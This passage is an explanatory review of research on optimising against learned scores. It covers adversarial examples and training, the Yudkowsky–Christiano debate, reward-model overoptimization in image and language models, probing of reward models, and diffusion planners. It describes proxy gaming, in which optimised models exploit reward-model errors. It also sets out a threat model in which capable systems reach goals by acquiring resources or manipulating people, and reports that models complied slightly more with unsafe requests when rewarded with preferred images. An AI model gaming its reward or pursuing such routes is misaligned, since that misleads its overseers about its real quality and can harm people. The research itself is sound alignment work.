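This is good evidence that much of the strangeness came from the search rather than from a lack of knowledge in the network. But the people who designed the penalties already knew that photographs are mostly smooth, and they could adjust the penalties until the output looked right. A designer who wanted to do the same for plans or futures would need to know what separates realistic good futures from freakish ones, and that knowledge is a large part of what the learned values were meant to supply.

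### Classifiers trained to withstand the search

A different approach leaves the search alone and changes the classifier. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work Davis describes, included the attack in the training. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, on pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

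For each picture, the program first searches for the small change δ that most increases the network's error. It repeatedly takes a gradient step and, if the altered picture is further than ε from the original, moves it back to that distance. Training then adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly. The network has to classify every image within ε of each example correctly, which generally takes a larger network than classifying the examples alone.

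Madry and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way and then attacked it with larger and larger changes. Its accuracy held up until the distance reached about 4, which is enough to turn 16 of the 784 pixels from fully black to fully white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that size, the changes stopped looking like noise and resembled edits a person would make with an eraser. The search turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by erasing part of the loop, and an 8 into a 3 by removing the middle of the left side. Some meaningless specks remained, and Madry and colleagues cautioned that attacks using other kinds of search might still succeed.

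In 2019 Shibani Santurkar, Madry and others generated pictures by running gradient ascent on a single adversarially trained classifier. The pictures looked like the intended categories, even without a separate penalty for unrealistic images. For a classifier of this kind, the answer to the 2019 commenter's question is much closer to yes.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo then tested whether such classifiers rely on the same features as people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, as Davis reports, they trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, and searched for changes of size up to 30 that would switch the classifiers' labels. Two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, and the greatest possible difference is about 388. A change of 30, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about 20 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

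People saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Changes designed to switch the classifiers' labels also switched people's judgements, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. This suggests the classifiers were using patterns that mean something to humans, since otherwise the changes should not have affected human viewers. The result also shows that, at least at a glance, small changes to an ordinary photograph can unexpectedly alter whether a person sees a dog. With unlimited time, people might have answered correctly more often.

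### Better searches on ordinary classifiers

Stanislav Fort's work shows that ordinary classifiers, too, can yield more natural images than the early searches suggested. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), written with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, and in further work in 2025, the search adjusts a set of versions of an image, from very coarse to very fine, and adds them together to form the picture. The search can then draw a large shape as easily as a speck, because a few coarse pixels are enough, whereas earlier searches adjusted a single full-size image. With this change, gradient ascent can produce natural-looking images from classifiers that were never trained to generate pictures.

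Fort's method adds no labelled examples, so the classifier must already have contained the information needed for natural images. The method does assume that pictures have structure at every scale, which partly serves the same purpose as Fleuret's penalty. A classifier that can be used to produce natural images may still be open to attack, since its score can lead one search to a good picture of a turtle and another to a speckled dog labelled "sundial".

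### How much of the oddity belongs to the concept

Fleuret and Fort changed only the search and got recognisable images from an ordinary classifier. Madry and Santurkar got a similar result by changing only the training. The strangeness of the highest-scoring images therefore has two causes, and removing either one makes the images more recognisable. The experiments with ordinary classifiers show that the network has learned real information about the category, while those with adversarially trained classifiers show that ordinary training mixes this information with other things that a strong search can exploit.

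Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, identified some of the other clues that classifiers use. In Davis's illustration of their experiment, researchers alter photographs of birds, in ways people don't notice, until a classifier labels them bicycles, and do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. They then train a new network on the altered pictures with these labels, which look wrong to any person. The new network is good at classifying normal photographs, so the invisible patterns must be real clues that go along with birds and bicycles in ordinary pictures. Training for accuracy gives a network no reason to prefer the clues that people use.

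Geometry accounts for another part. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres, but these were too rare for random testing to find.

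Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, used a similar task to show the opposite mistake, in which a classifier's output stays the same despite a change that matters. Their points lay in 100 dimensions, on spheres with radii of 0.8 and 1, and their network could use only 90 of the directions. After 64 million examples its error rate was below 1 in 10,000. But they could move a point along the other 10 directions from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. With real digits, they turned a 3 into an 8 while a classifier with 98.64 percent accuracy still labelled it a 3. With faces, they changed a face substantially and the network still identified it as the same person.

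Tang and colleagues call what the classifier ignored a missing feature, so this is more evidence against Grace's claim that machine learning rarely errs by omission. The omission did no harm on typical examples, because the missing feature usually varied along with others that the network did use. Most of their examples got past detectors that other researchers had designed for small, invisible changes. They warn that training a network to drop unnecessary features may even make missing ones easier to exploit. The usual form of adversarial training only trains a network to label pictures close to a 3 as a 3. It does little about pictures far from a 3 that the network still labels as one, and an unlimited search may reach those pictures.

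### The disagreement about squiggles

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a more hopeful view, disagreed about whether better training would eventually remove such errors. In a comment on a summary of Christiano's research programme, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, would leave "weird squiggles" in what they learned. He meant special inputs, absent from the training data, that the network treats as typical but labels differently from how people intended. He did not expect more computing power alone to remove them, and he doubted that anyone would have a competitive method free of them by the time people tried to build general AI by machine learning. He also thought a capable system would encounter such inputs on its own. Any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one, so a system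 that pursues such goals keeps producing inputs unlike its training data.

Christiano replied that getting every small variation of a picture right probably takes a bigger network, and so more data, than getting most pictures right, but that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. He also argued that a system only has to avoid failures that nobody can recover from, not match human judgement exactly. It can avoid them by staying well away from anything irreversible, even if its idea of a good outcome is wrong in places. As the system begins to produce strange inputs, its developers can train it on those as well. He put the chance that alignment would scale up in this way at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be arguing for less than one in ten.

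Another participant doubted that a system could stay far from catastrophe while doing something as large as preventing nuclear war. Such a task consists of many small decisions, and if the system's errors are correlated, the same mistake could spoil many of them. A safety margin around each decision would not help much.

Six years later, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compared these predictions with the research. Davis said he was not an expert, and that robust machine learning was an active research area that nobody could call solved or unsolved. But he took Gaziv's result as a clue that removing the squiggles might be feasible. He thought that invisible but useful patterns and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explained most adversarial examples, and that better methods, perhaps needing more computing power, could deal with them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between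 an optimist and a pessimist, contains the same argument, that there is more hope of training the squiggles away if they are features that help a network classify than if they are an inevitable defect of the method.

The evidence favours Christiano on the narrower question of small changes to pictures. Adversarial training needs bigger networks, as he expected, and it brings classifiers' judgements closer to human ones. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. Gaziv and colleagues tested a much weaker adversary, which used ordinary gradient methods to make changes of limited size to real photographs. A classifier can pass that test and still give its highest scores to terrible images outside the range they searched.

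Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI alignment, made the strongest objection in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Adversarial training requires the designer to specify which attacks to defend against. For pictures, this can be "any change smaller than ε", but for values the attacker is a superintelligent system trying to optimise the universe, and the only safe assumption seems to be that it may do anything. Training also requires correct labels. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the program can copy the old label. This doesn't work for values because, as Wentsworth had objected to Grace, nobody knows the right measure of distance.

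Developers could ask people to judge each new situation instead. Dai thought this would be slow and expensive because machine learning needs so many examples. He also found the idea frightening because human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own, and he cited Gaziv's wormholes as evidence.

Dai also suspected that adversarial training treats only the symptoms, because image classifiers put too much weight on fine detail and give confident answers even when detail and overall shape conflict. Another commenter replied that larger models largely no longer have this problem. When shape and texture disagree, people go by shape 96 percent of the time, and a vision model with about 20 billion parameters did so 87 percent of the time, more than any earlier one. Dai asked whether size alone had caused the improvement or whether researchers had also been designing their models to behave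 more like people. He pointed out that, either way, the improvement took a decade or more after people noticed adversarial examples, and that a fix for values that took as long might come too late. The other commenter agreed that larger models still have adversarial examples, but expected them to look less weird to people.

In another exchange under the same essay, a reader questioned whether the categories that matter have boundaries as clear as those between pictures of animals. The reader argued that whether a business plan will make money can depend on tiny details, so no classifier could be right about every slightly altered plan. Davis answered that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that he was worried about a learned approximation that is accurate on normal plans and wrong on artificial ones. Adversarial training is still harder to apply to plans, because it assumes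 that near neighbours share a label, and a tiny change to a plan can change whether it makes money. Mistakes are also harder to spot than in the image experiments. Anyone can see that a cat has three faces, but the flaw in an unusual plan may stay hidden until somebody has carried it out.

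## Experiments: generators trained or steered toward a learned score

Most of the searches on classifiers could set any pixel to any colour, and only an added penalty, if there was one, kept the results close to ordinary pictures. A search that uses a generator can start from its ordinary outputs. Developers who want prettier pictures or more helpful answers push a generator toward a learned score gradually, so people can inspect the outputs at each stage and see when they start to get worse.

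### Guidance in image generators

Anyone who has typed a description into an image generator has probably used a mild version of this. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI introduced classifier guidance in 2021. At each step of turning noise into a picture, the program calculates how to change the unfinished picture so that a classifier would rate it more likely to show, say, a corgi. It adds that change to the ordinary denoising step, after multiplying it by a number called the guidance scale, s. The finished pictures then roughly follow

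p(x) × p(corgi | x)^s

By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of corgi pictures when s = 1. Raising s above 1 has the same effect as raising β in the earlier formula for moving from sampling to maximising, where the score is now the logarithm of the classifier's probability.

Dhariwal and Nichol started from a generator that had learned from pictures without category labels. At a scale of s = 1, their classifier gave the intended categories a probability of around 50 percent, but the pictures didn't look like those categories to a person. At larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100 percent, and a scale of 10 produced convincing corgis. More optimisation pressure improved the pictures, at least up to that scale.

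Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans of Google then found a way to do without the classifier. They trained a single diffusion model and left out the label for a fraction of the training pictures, so that it learned to predict the noise both with a label and without one. At each step the program combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without label + s × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

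The bracket captures what distinguishes corgis from pictures in general, and a scale above 1 exaggerates that difference. This method is called classifier-free guidance, but it still contains an implicit classifier, because the bracket corresponds to the ratio of p(x | corgi) to p(x). The same kind of ratio drove the search away from ordinary faces in the one-number example.

A variation on the example shows how the scale reduces variety. Suppose that pictures matching a caption have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that pictures in general have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. At a scale of 7.5, a common default for the generator Stable Diffusion, the formula gives a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The generated pictures vary less than half as much as the pictures that match the caption, and their mean has moved away from that of pictures in general. They don't run off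 to infinity here, because pictures in general are spread widely enough to cover both sides of the matching ones.

Real generators behave similarly. Ho and Salimans found that a little guidance produced the set of pictures that best matched real photographs. More guidance made each picture a clearer example of its category but made the set less varied. At very high guidance scales, colours become garish. The Google team behind Imagen traced this to pixel values outside the range of the training pictures, and reduced it by rescaling the values at every step. Even an over-guided picture of a corgi still shows a corgi, because p(x) stays in the formula and keeps the result near pictures to which the generator gives a high probability.

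### Training an image generator on a score

Guidance leaves the generator unchanged, but Black and colleagues modified it in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treated each denoising step as a decision, scored only the finished picture, and adjusted the model to make the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. They started with Stable Diffusion and, for the experiments on visual quality, used the names of 45 common animals as prompts.

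One of their scores measured how small a file the picture would compress to. Training on it removed the backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. Another came from a model, released by the open-data group LAION, that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty. After training on that score, a generator that had made naturalistic pictures of animals began to make artistic drawings of them. Many people might prefer the drawings, but nobody had asked for them, and somebody who wanted a photograph of a rabbit would have found the trained model less useful. The exact scores from this early work need some care, because *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reported a bug in the original code for the beauty score and used corrected results that Black and colleagues supplied.

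*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) tested for damage that the training score does not reflect. It trained a generator on one learned score, such as the beauty predictor or a model of people's choices between pictures, and then tested the generator on ImageReward, a different model of human preference. If the first score keeps rising while the second falls, training has probably begun to exploit errors in the first score.

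*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) treats over-optimisation and loss of variety as the two key failures. Over-optimisation means pushing outputs toward a learned score past the point where their true quality starts to fall. The researchers checked whether pictures still matched their prompts and measured how much the pictures varied, both across all prompts and within a single one. They compared their method with Black's and with a faster one that follows the slope of the score directly, using the rival methods' pictures from the last saved version before a significant collapse. By 2025, then, researchers in this field expected such a collapse if training continued long enough.

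Checking with a different score can miss errors that both scores share. ImageReward and the training scores all come from human judgements of generated or collected pictures, so they may overrate some of the same pictures.

### Over-optimisation curves for language models

To measure over-optimisation exactly, researchers need to know the true quality of every output, and asking people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these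 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Each smaller model was a proxy, an imperfect copy of the gold model, and the researchers could check it against the gold model's scores at any time.

They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score as they went. They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score began at zero by definition. With both methods it rose, reached a peak and fell, and two simple curves fitted it well:

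best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula. Roughly, α describes how much real improvement the optimisation brings at first, and β describes how quickly the errors of the proxy overtake it. A little calculus gives the rest:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
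|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gold score is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Because the divergence is d squared, best-of-n sampling loses all its gains at four times the divergence where they peak, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the original model.

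Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the result. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but other forms fitted worse.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Small changes in β shift the peak a lot. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats. If β falls to 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at about 20 nats. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times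 on the same comparisons made no difference.

The size of the language model made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score was also about the same. This is mildly reassuring, since a more capable model might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

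The usual penalty for divergence did little to prevent this damage. At a given divergence, it let the language model reach a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their training set-up.

If the proxy's error and true quality were independent bell curves, part of every gain in the proxy would be real, and half of it if their spreads were equal. The gold score fell instead of levelling off, so there must be another explanation, and Gao and colleagues mostly blamed the proxy's behaviour on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers are better among ordinary ones, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people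 wanted short ones. Kwa and colleagues later suspected this kind of link between error and quality.

The fitted curve also gives an estimate of the benefit of Christiano's proposal to keep training a system on the strange inputs it starts to produce. Suppose developers stop k times along the way, each time collecting fresh judgements and training a new proxy. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

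The experiment measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the one that worried Fernandez, between people's judgements and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### An over-optimised summary

An earlier OpenAI experiment used human judges throughout. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between summaries. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation against the reward model, but much less after a lot.

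One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The heavily optimised model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It then mentions logistics and damage to his long-term fitness, adds a string of question marks, and ends with swearing about a "policy" and a plea to change it. The summary contains most of the information a judge would look for, namely who the person is, what he wants and what is stopping him. But the model has crammed it into one barely grammatical sentence and invented a policy to complain about. A summary of a different post, about an employee, had almost the same structure, including the misspelled verb and the swearing.

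Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits them. Its gold score was the share of comparisons that the model's answers won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The exact shape is less certain than the fall itself, since a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Padding answers is the most obvious way to game the score, but correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.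 Such a law would probably be more useful to a developer deciding how much human judgement to collect.

### Strange outputs and bland ones

The Reddit summaries were both strange and alike, and the β formula explains why the two often go together. Outputs converge on the one that scores highest. When that output is ordinary, they are similar but acceptable. They become nonsensical, and soon identical, when it lies far outside the ordinary range.

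The loss of variety matches Yudkowsky's example of boredom even more closely than the endless buttons on the fake remote control did. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can rate each of a thousand identical answers as excellent without accounting for the repetition. Its training examples are pairs of single answers, which show almost nothing about the value of variety, so no amount of such data would teach the model that value. Developers can restore variety, for instance by penalising divergence from a varied starting model, but only if they remember that variety matters.

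*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models' answers to open-ended requests are so similar that they threaten human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, many models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, and their answers reportedly fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the answers, ran clustering methods on them and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. All three analyses contradicted the claim that the answers fall into two groups. They also objected that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to one question are bound to resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison.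 Changing only the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, although the original study had concluded that the remedy must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real.

Even if different models were confirmed to give similar answers, that would not show that optimisation caused the similarity. Developers train on much of the same text, which could produce similar answers without any reward model. The image experiments are better evidence of optimisation's effect, because researchers compared the same generator before and after training on a score.

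### The best possible word

All these experiments stopped well short of the highest possible score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found the exact maximum by limiting replies to a single token (one of the words or word fragments from which language models build text) and checking every one. They gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including bits of computer code, emoji and scraps of other languages.

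For one small model, "LOVE" in capitals scored highest, at 4.56. "Felicity" came second, followed by other spellings of "love", "sonder" (a recently coined word for realising that strangers have lives as rich as one's own), "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss". "Hitler", "murderers" and a number of slurs scored lowest, near −9.5.

The search covered every possibility, with no penalty to keep it near ordinary answers, and its result was sensible. This supports Grace more directly than typical faces do, because it concerns the true maximum of a learned value. But the test is limited, since a quarter of a million single tokens is a tiny space compared with the possible pages of text, and it offers few chances to combine features in ways that no person ever has.

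Even here there were errors, such as "pathologist" scoring about as badly as "killers". References to some identity groups also scored very low, possibly because training against offensive text had taught the models to avoid the groups along with the insults. The ten models also disagreed widely about the best and worst answers, although their developers had trained them for similar purposes. Christian and colleagues also found that the replies fine-tuned language models rated most probable were common words such as "The" and "A", so for text, too, the most probable output is not the highest-scoring one.

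### Optimising against a model's own preferences

Soares asked to see the maximally face-like image. The closest equivalent for values came in 2026, when Richard Ren and colleagues searched for the inputs that language models most prefer. Their project, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, mainly aimed to find out whether models behave as if some experiences are good or bad for them.

The first step was to measure ordinary preferences. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes it, the researchers showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted a scale to the choices. Each option gets an average value μ and a spread σ, and the values must predict how often a model picks A over B:

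probability of choosing A = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Larger models made more consistent choices. The ordinary preferences look fairly human. On the scale for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, hearing a user's good personal news scored 2.30 and creative work 1.32, while tedious tasks scored −0.33 and help with fraud −1.13. One oddity is that attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules scored −1.63, worse than a conversation with a user in crisis at −1.34.

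To find extreme examples in text, the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write short descriptions that a model would choose over the alternatives. The winning text for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a list of pleasant things that could come from a greeting card: sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread, a loved one's hand, a cup of tea.

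For images they used gradient descent on the pixels, as in the experiments on classifiers. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walkthrough of the paper, the search for the version of Qwen 2.5 72B that can process images began with random noise, which scored about −2. By roughly step 75 the score had passed that of the best natural picture, and by the end of the 500 steps it had levelled off near 4.5. The final image still looks like coloured static to people. When asked what such images showed, models described kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden with deer and rainbows.

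The researchers also had models rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions. The models ranked the optimised images above 97 to 100 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". A reversed search produced images that the models ranked below nearly everything, including an asteroid destroying the Earth.

Soares's prediction came true for images. The image a model prefers most, among those the search could reach, looks like nothing a person would value, although the same model's ordinary preferences are mostly sensible. Center for AI Safety researchers likewise wrote that models have many preferences alien to human values and that blindly maximising them would probably not suit people.

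The text result is harder to interpret. The highest-scoring text describes a cosy afternoon, which people do value, so it isn't monstrous. But its rank is disturbing, because in contrived comparisons models chose it over saving a human life. The text may also look human partly because the researchers asked for that. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, an angry blog post by The Posthumanist that argues for the moral status of AI, says the idyllic scenes came from a search restricted to things that could plausibly happen, and that without the restriction the winning text did not look human at all. If so, the restriction had the same effect as the smoothness penalty in Fleuret's pictures of turtles.

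The static can fairly be read as a fault in the models' vision, with their values intact. If a model takes the static for kittens and a laughing baby, it likes what people like but misperceives the image. A system acting on its preferences would still fill the world with static, though, and even a real picture of kittens should not rank above a cure for cancer.

The images optimised for one model had little or no effect on another, unlike many adversarial examples, which often fool several classifiers at once. The search exploited something peculiar to each model, so checking the images with a second model could probably have revealed the problem. This gives some support to testing image generators on a score not used in their training.

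It is less clear that the score measures anything as deep as a value. Williams argues that the study does not separate pleasure from related things such as preferences, value judgements and role-play, any of which a question about happiness might draw out. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, who thought it unclear whether the models were expressing their own feelings or portraying what a helpful assistant would feel. For the dispute about fragility, whether the models feel anything matters less than whether the score guides what they do.

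To some extent it does. The researchers let models choose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, each leading to a different kind of image. Over 100 rounds, three models came to pick the option with the optimised images 61, 82 and 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. But when the researchers offered the images as a reward for answering unsafe requests, the models complied only slightly more often, usually by less than 5 percentage points and seldom by more than 10. A system that made every choice for the sake of this score would have complied far more often.

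## Experiments: planners, game players and protein designers that must beat their examples

The image and language generators in those experiments had plenty of good examples to learn from. The critics' best point concerns tasks that have none. A face generator succeeds by producing more of what it has seen, but nobody can collect a thousand cures for Alzheimer's disease to train a generator on. A system that has to do better than people must find outputs that are rare or absent in its data. It has to search for them, guided by a score, and a search that finds better outputs will also find outputs whose scores are too high.

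### The 2022 exchange

In a comment thread about Soares's tweet, an optimist wrote that the best generators sample rather than maximise how face-like a picture is, and that Soares was wrong to expect trouble if people made them optimise harder. The optimist argued that diffusion models already allow a great deal of optimisation during generation, and that developers could build planning agents the same way.

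A critic replied that imitating samples doesn't help a system match human performance, let alone exceed it. To do better, developers must either connect several specialised simulators by hand or use something like reinforcement learning, which soon shows the failures that worried people. The critic also expected a discriminator's top-scoring face to be horrifying. The optimist answered that people rarely search for such a picture unless they want one, and took this as a concession that generators work if people use them properly. The optimist also made the testable claim that turning up the steering in a diffusion planner gives plans with higher utility that look less and less realistic.

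The reply to Grace that described tampered cameras sided with the critic. It argued that any system that reliably achieves a goal beyond everyone's present reach, such as preventing all disease, must almost by definition find "new and strange routes" to it, and that most such routes would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. It also predicted that competition would make goals harder over time. For example, an AI that places advertisements well may win an election easily at first, but winning becomes harder once the other party has one too.

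The critics' premise needs qualifying, because sampling can beat the examples to some extent. If a generator has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem on each try, a hundred tries will produce at least one solution about 63 percent of the time, and anyone who can recognise a solution can pick it out. Generators can also combine parts of different examples. Experiments can show how much these methods improve on the examples, and robot planning is a good test because a plan either works or it doesn't.

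### Optimising a plan through a learned model

A common way to plan is to train a network, called a world model, to predict a robot's next state from its current state and an action. A separate program, the optimiser, then searches for the sequence of actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, write that this combination rarely works as described. Powerful optimisers exploit the model's errors, and the resulting plans often look more like adversarial examples than good plans. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can gain speed by pressing its foot through the floor, the optimiser will plan a route that does this repeatedly. Many researchers have therefore deliberately used weak optimisers, such as ones that try random sequences of actions and keep the best.

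A planner can exploit its model's errors even when they are modest. Suppose it compares a thousand equally good plans, and the model's errors in rating them follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest rating will be overrated by about 3.2 units, and the planner will have chosen it entirely because of that error.

Errors also grow with distance, which hurts long plans most. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple example in which a robot on a line must step left or right to reach a goal T steps away. The robot has a learned estimate of the distance to the goal from any point, with random errors proportional to the distance, and σ is the typical size of an error as a fraction of the distance. It moves in whichever direction looks closer. The chance that it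 steps the wrong way is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a number. With errors of 10 percent and a goal 100 steps away, the robot steps the wrong way 44 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. If it first picks a subgoal 10 steps away and then walks to that, the chance falls to at most 16 percent. Nobody attacked the estimate here, and the search was a comparison of two options.

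### Diffuser

Janner and colleagues built a planner called Diffuser, which merges the model and the optimiser. It is a diffusion model trained on recordings of robots moving, and it produces a whole plan at once. The plan is a grid in which each column holds the robot's state and action at one moment. At each denoising step, Diffuser adjusts every column using only the nearby columns, which keeps neighbouring moments consistent. Over many steps, the whole plan becomes coherent.

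A second network learns to predict a plan's total reward, and the slope of its prediction shifts the grid a little toward higher reward at each denoising step, just as a classifier steers an image generator. The resulting plans roughly follow the earlier β formula, with Diffuser as the starting model and total reward as the score. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again from where it ends up. When the task is to reach a place, Diffuser needs no reward, because the program fixes the first and last columns at the start and the goal and Diffuser fills in the rest.

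Janner and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where a score of 100 matches a reference expert. The training recordings showed a robot wandering between random points. Diffuser averaged 119.5, against 47.0 for the best earlier learning method they compared. When the goal changed between attempts, Diffuser averaged 129.4 and the earlier method fell to 16.9. A conventional optimiser averaged only 16.2, even though it used the true physics of the maze and so had no learned errors to exploit. Ordinary search can therefore fail simply because it never finds a distant goal.

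The researchers did use reward steering on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. Plain imitation of the recordings scored 51.9 on average and Diffuser scored 77.5, about level with the best rival methods. The gains varied widely between sets of recordings. On one set from a hopping robot, imitation scored 18.1 and Diffuser 93.6, while on one set from a running robot they scored 42.6 and 42.8.

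These results count against a strict version of the critic's claim, since a generator with mild steering did much better than its examples. Diffuser also makes some plans that are new as a whole, though their pieces are familiar. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight pieces where they cross. But *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes how such planners tend to favour plans like their training data over new combinations. When a user requires the route to pass through a particular point, they often produce a poor or impossible route.

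Janner and colleagues also used the trained Diffuser as an ordinary world model inside a conventional optimiser, which did no better than acting at random. This fits the optimist's picture well, because the same learned knowledge was useful when the program sampled from it instead of running a separate search on top of it. Janner and colleagues didn't establish why the optimiser failed, though, and exploitation may be only part of the reason, since the same kind of optimiser did badly in the mazes even with perfect physics.

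### Turning up the steering

The optimist's claim about stronger steering turns out to be half right. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a related system, which generates single actions and not whole plans, at seven strengths of steering. The scores are averages of what the simulated robots actually achieved:

| Steering strength | Walking and running tasks | Four-legged robot in a maze |
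|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 37.9 |
| 10 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 15 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| 25 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| 30 | 68.8 | 57.8 |

Steering greatly improved results up to a strength of about 10 or 15, then began to worsen them. The researchers attribute the decline to overly strong steering producing actions unlike anything in the data. Predicted utility therefore keeps rising while real utility peaks and falls, as it did for the language models that Gao and colleagues over-optimised. The fall was gentle, and at twice the best strength both scores were still above those for the weakest steering, partly because the score used for steering had a limited range. *DynaGuide* (2025), which steers robot actions in a similar way, notes that earlier work had found strong steering could make movements jerky or incoherent, and uses a modified procedure that tolerates stronger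 steering.

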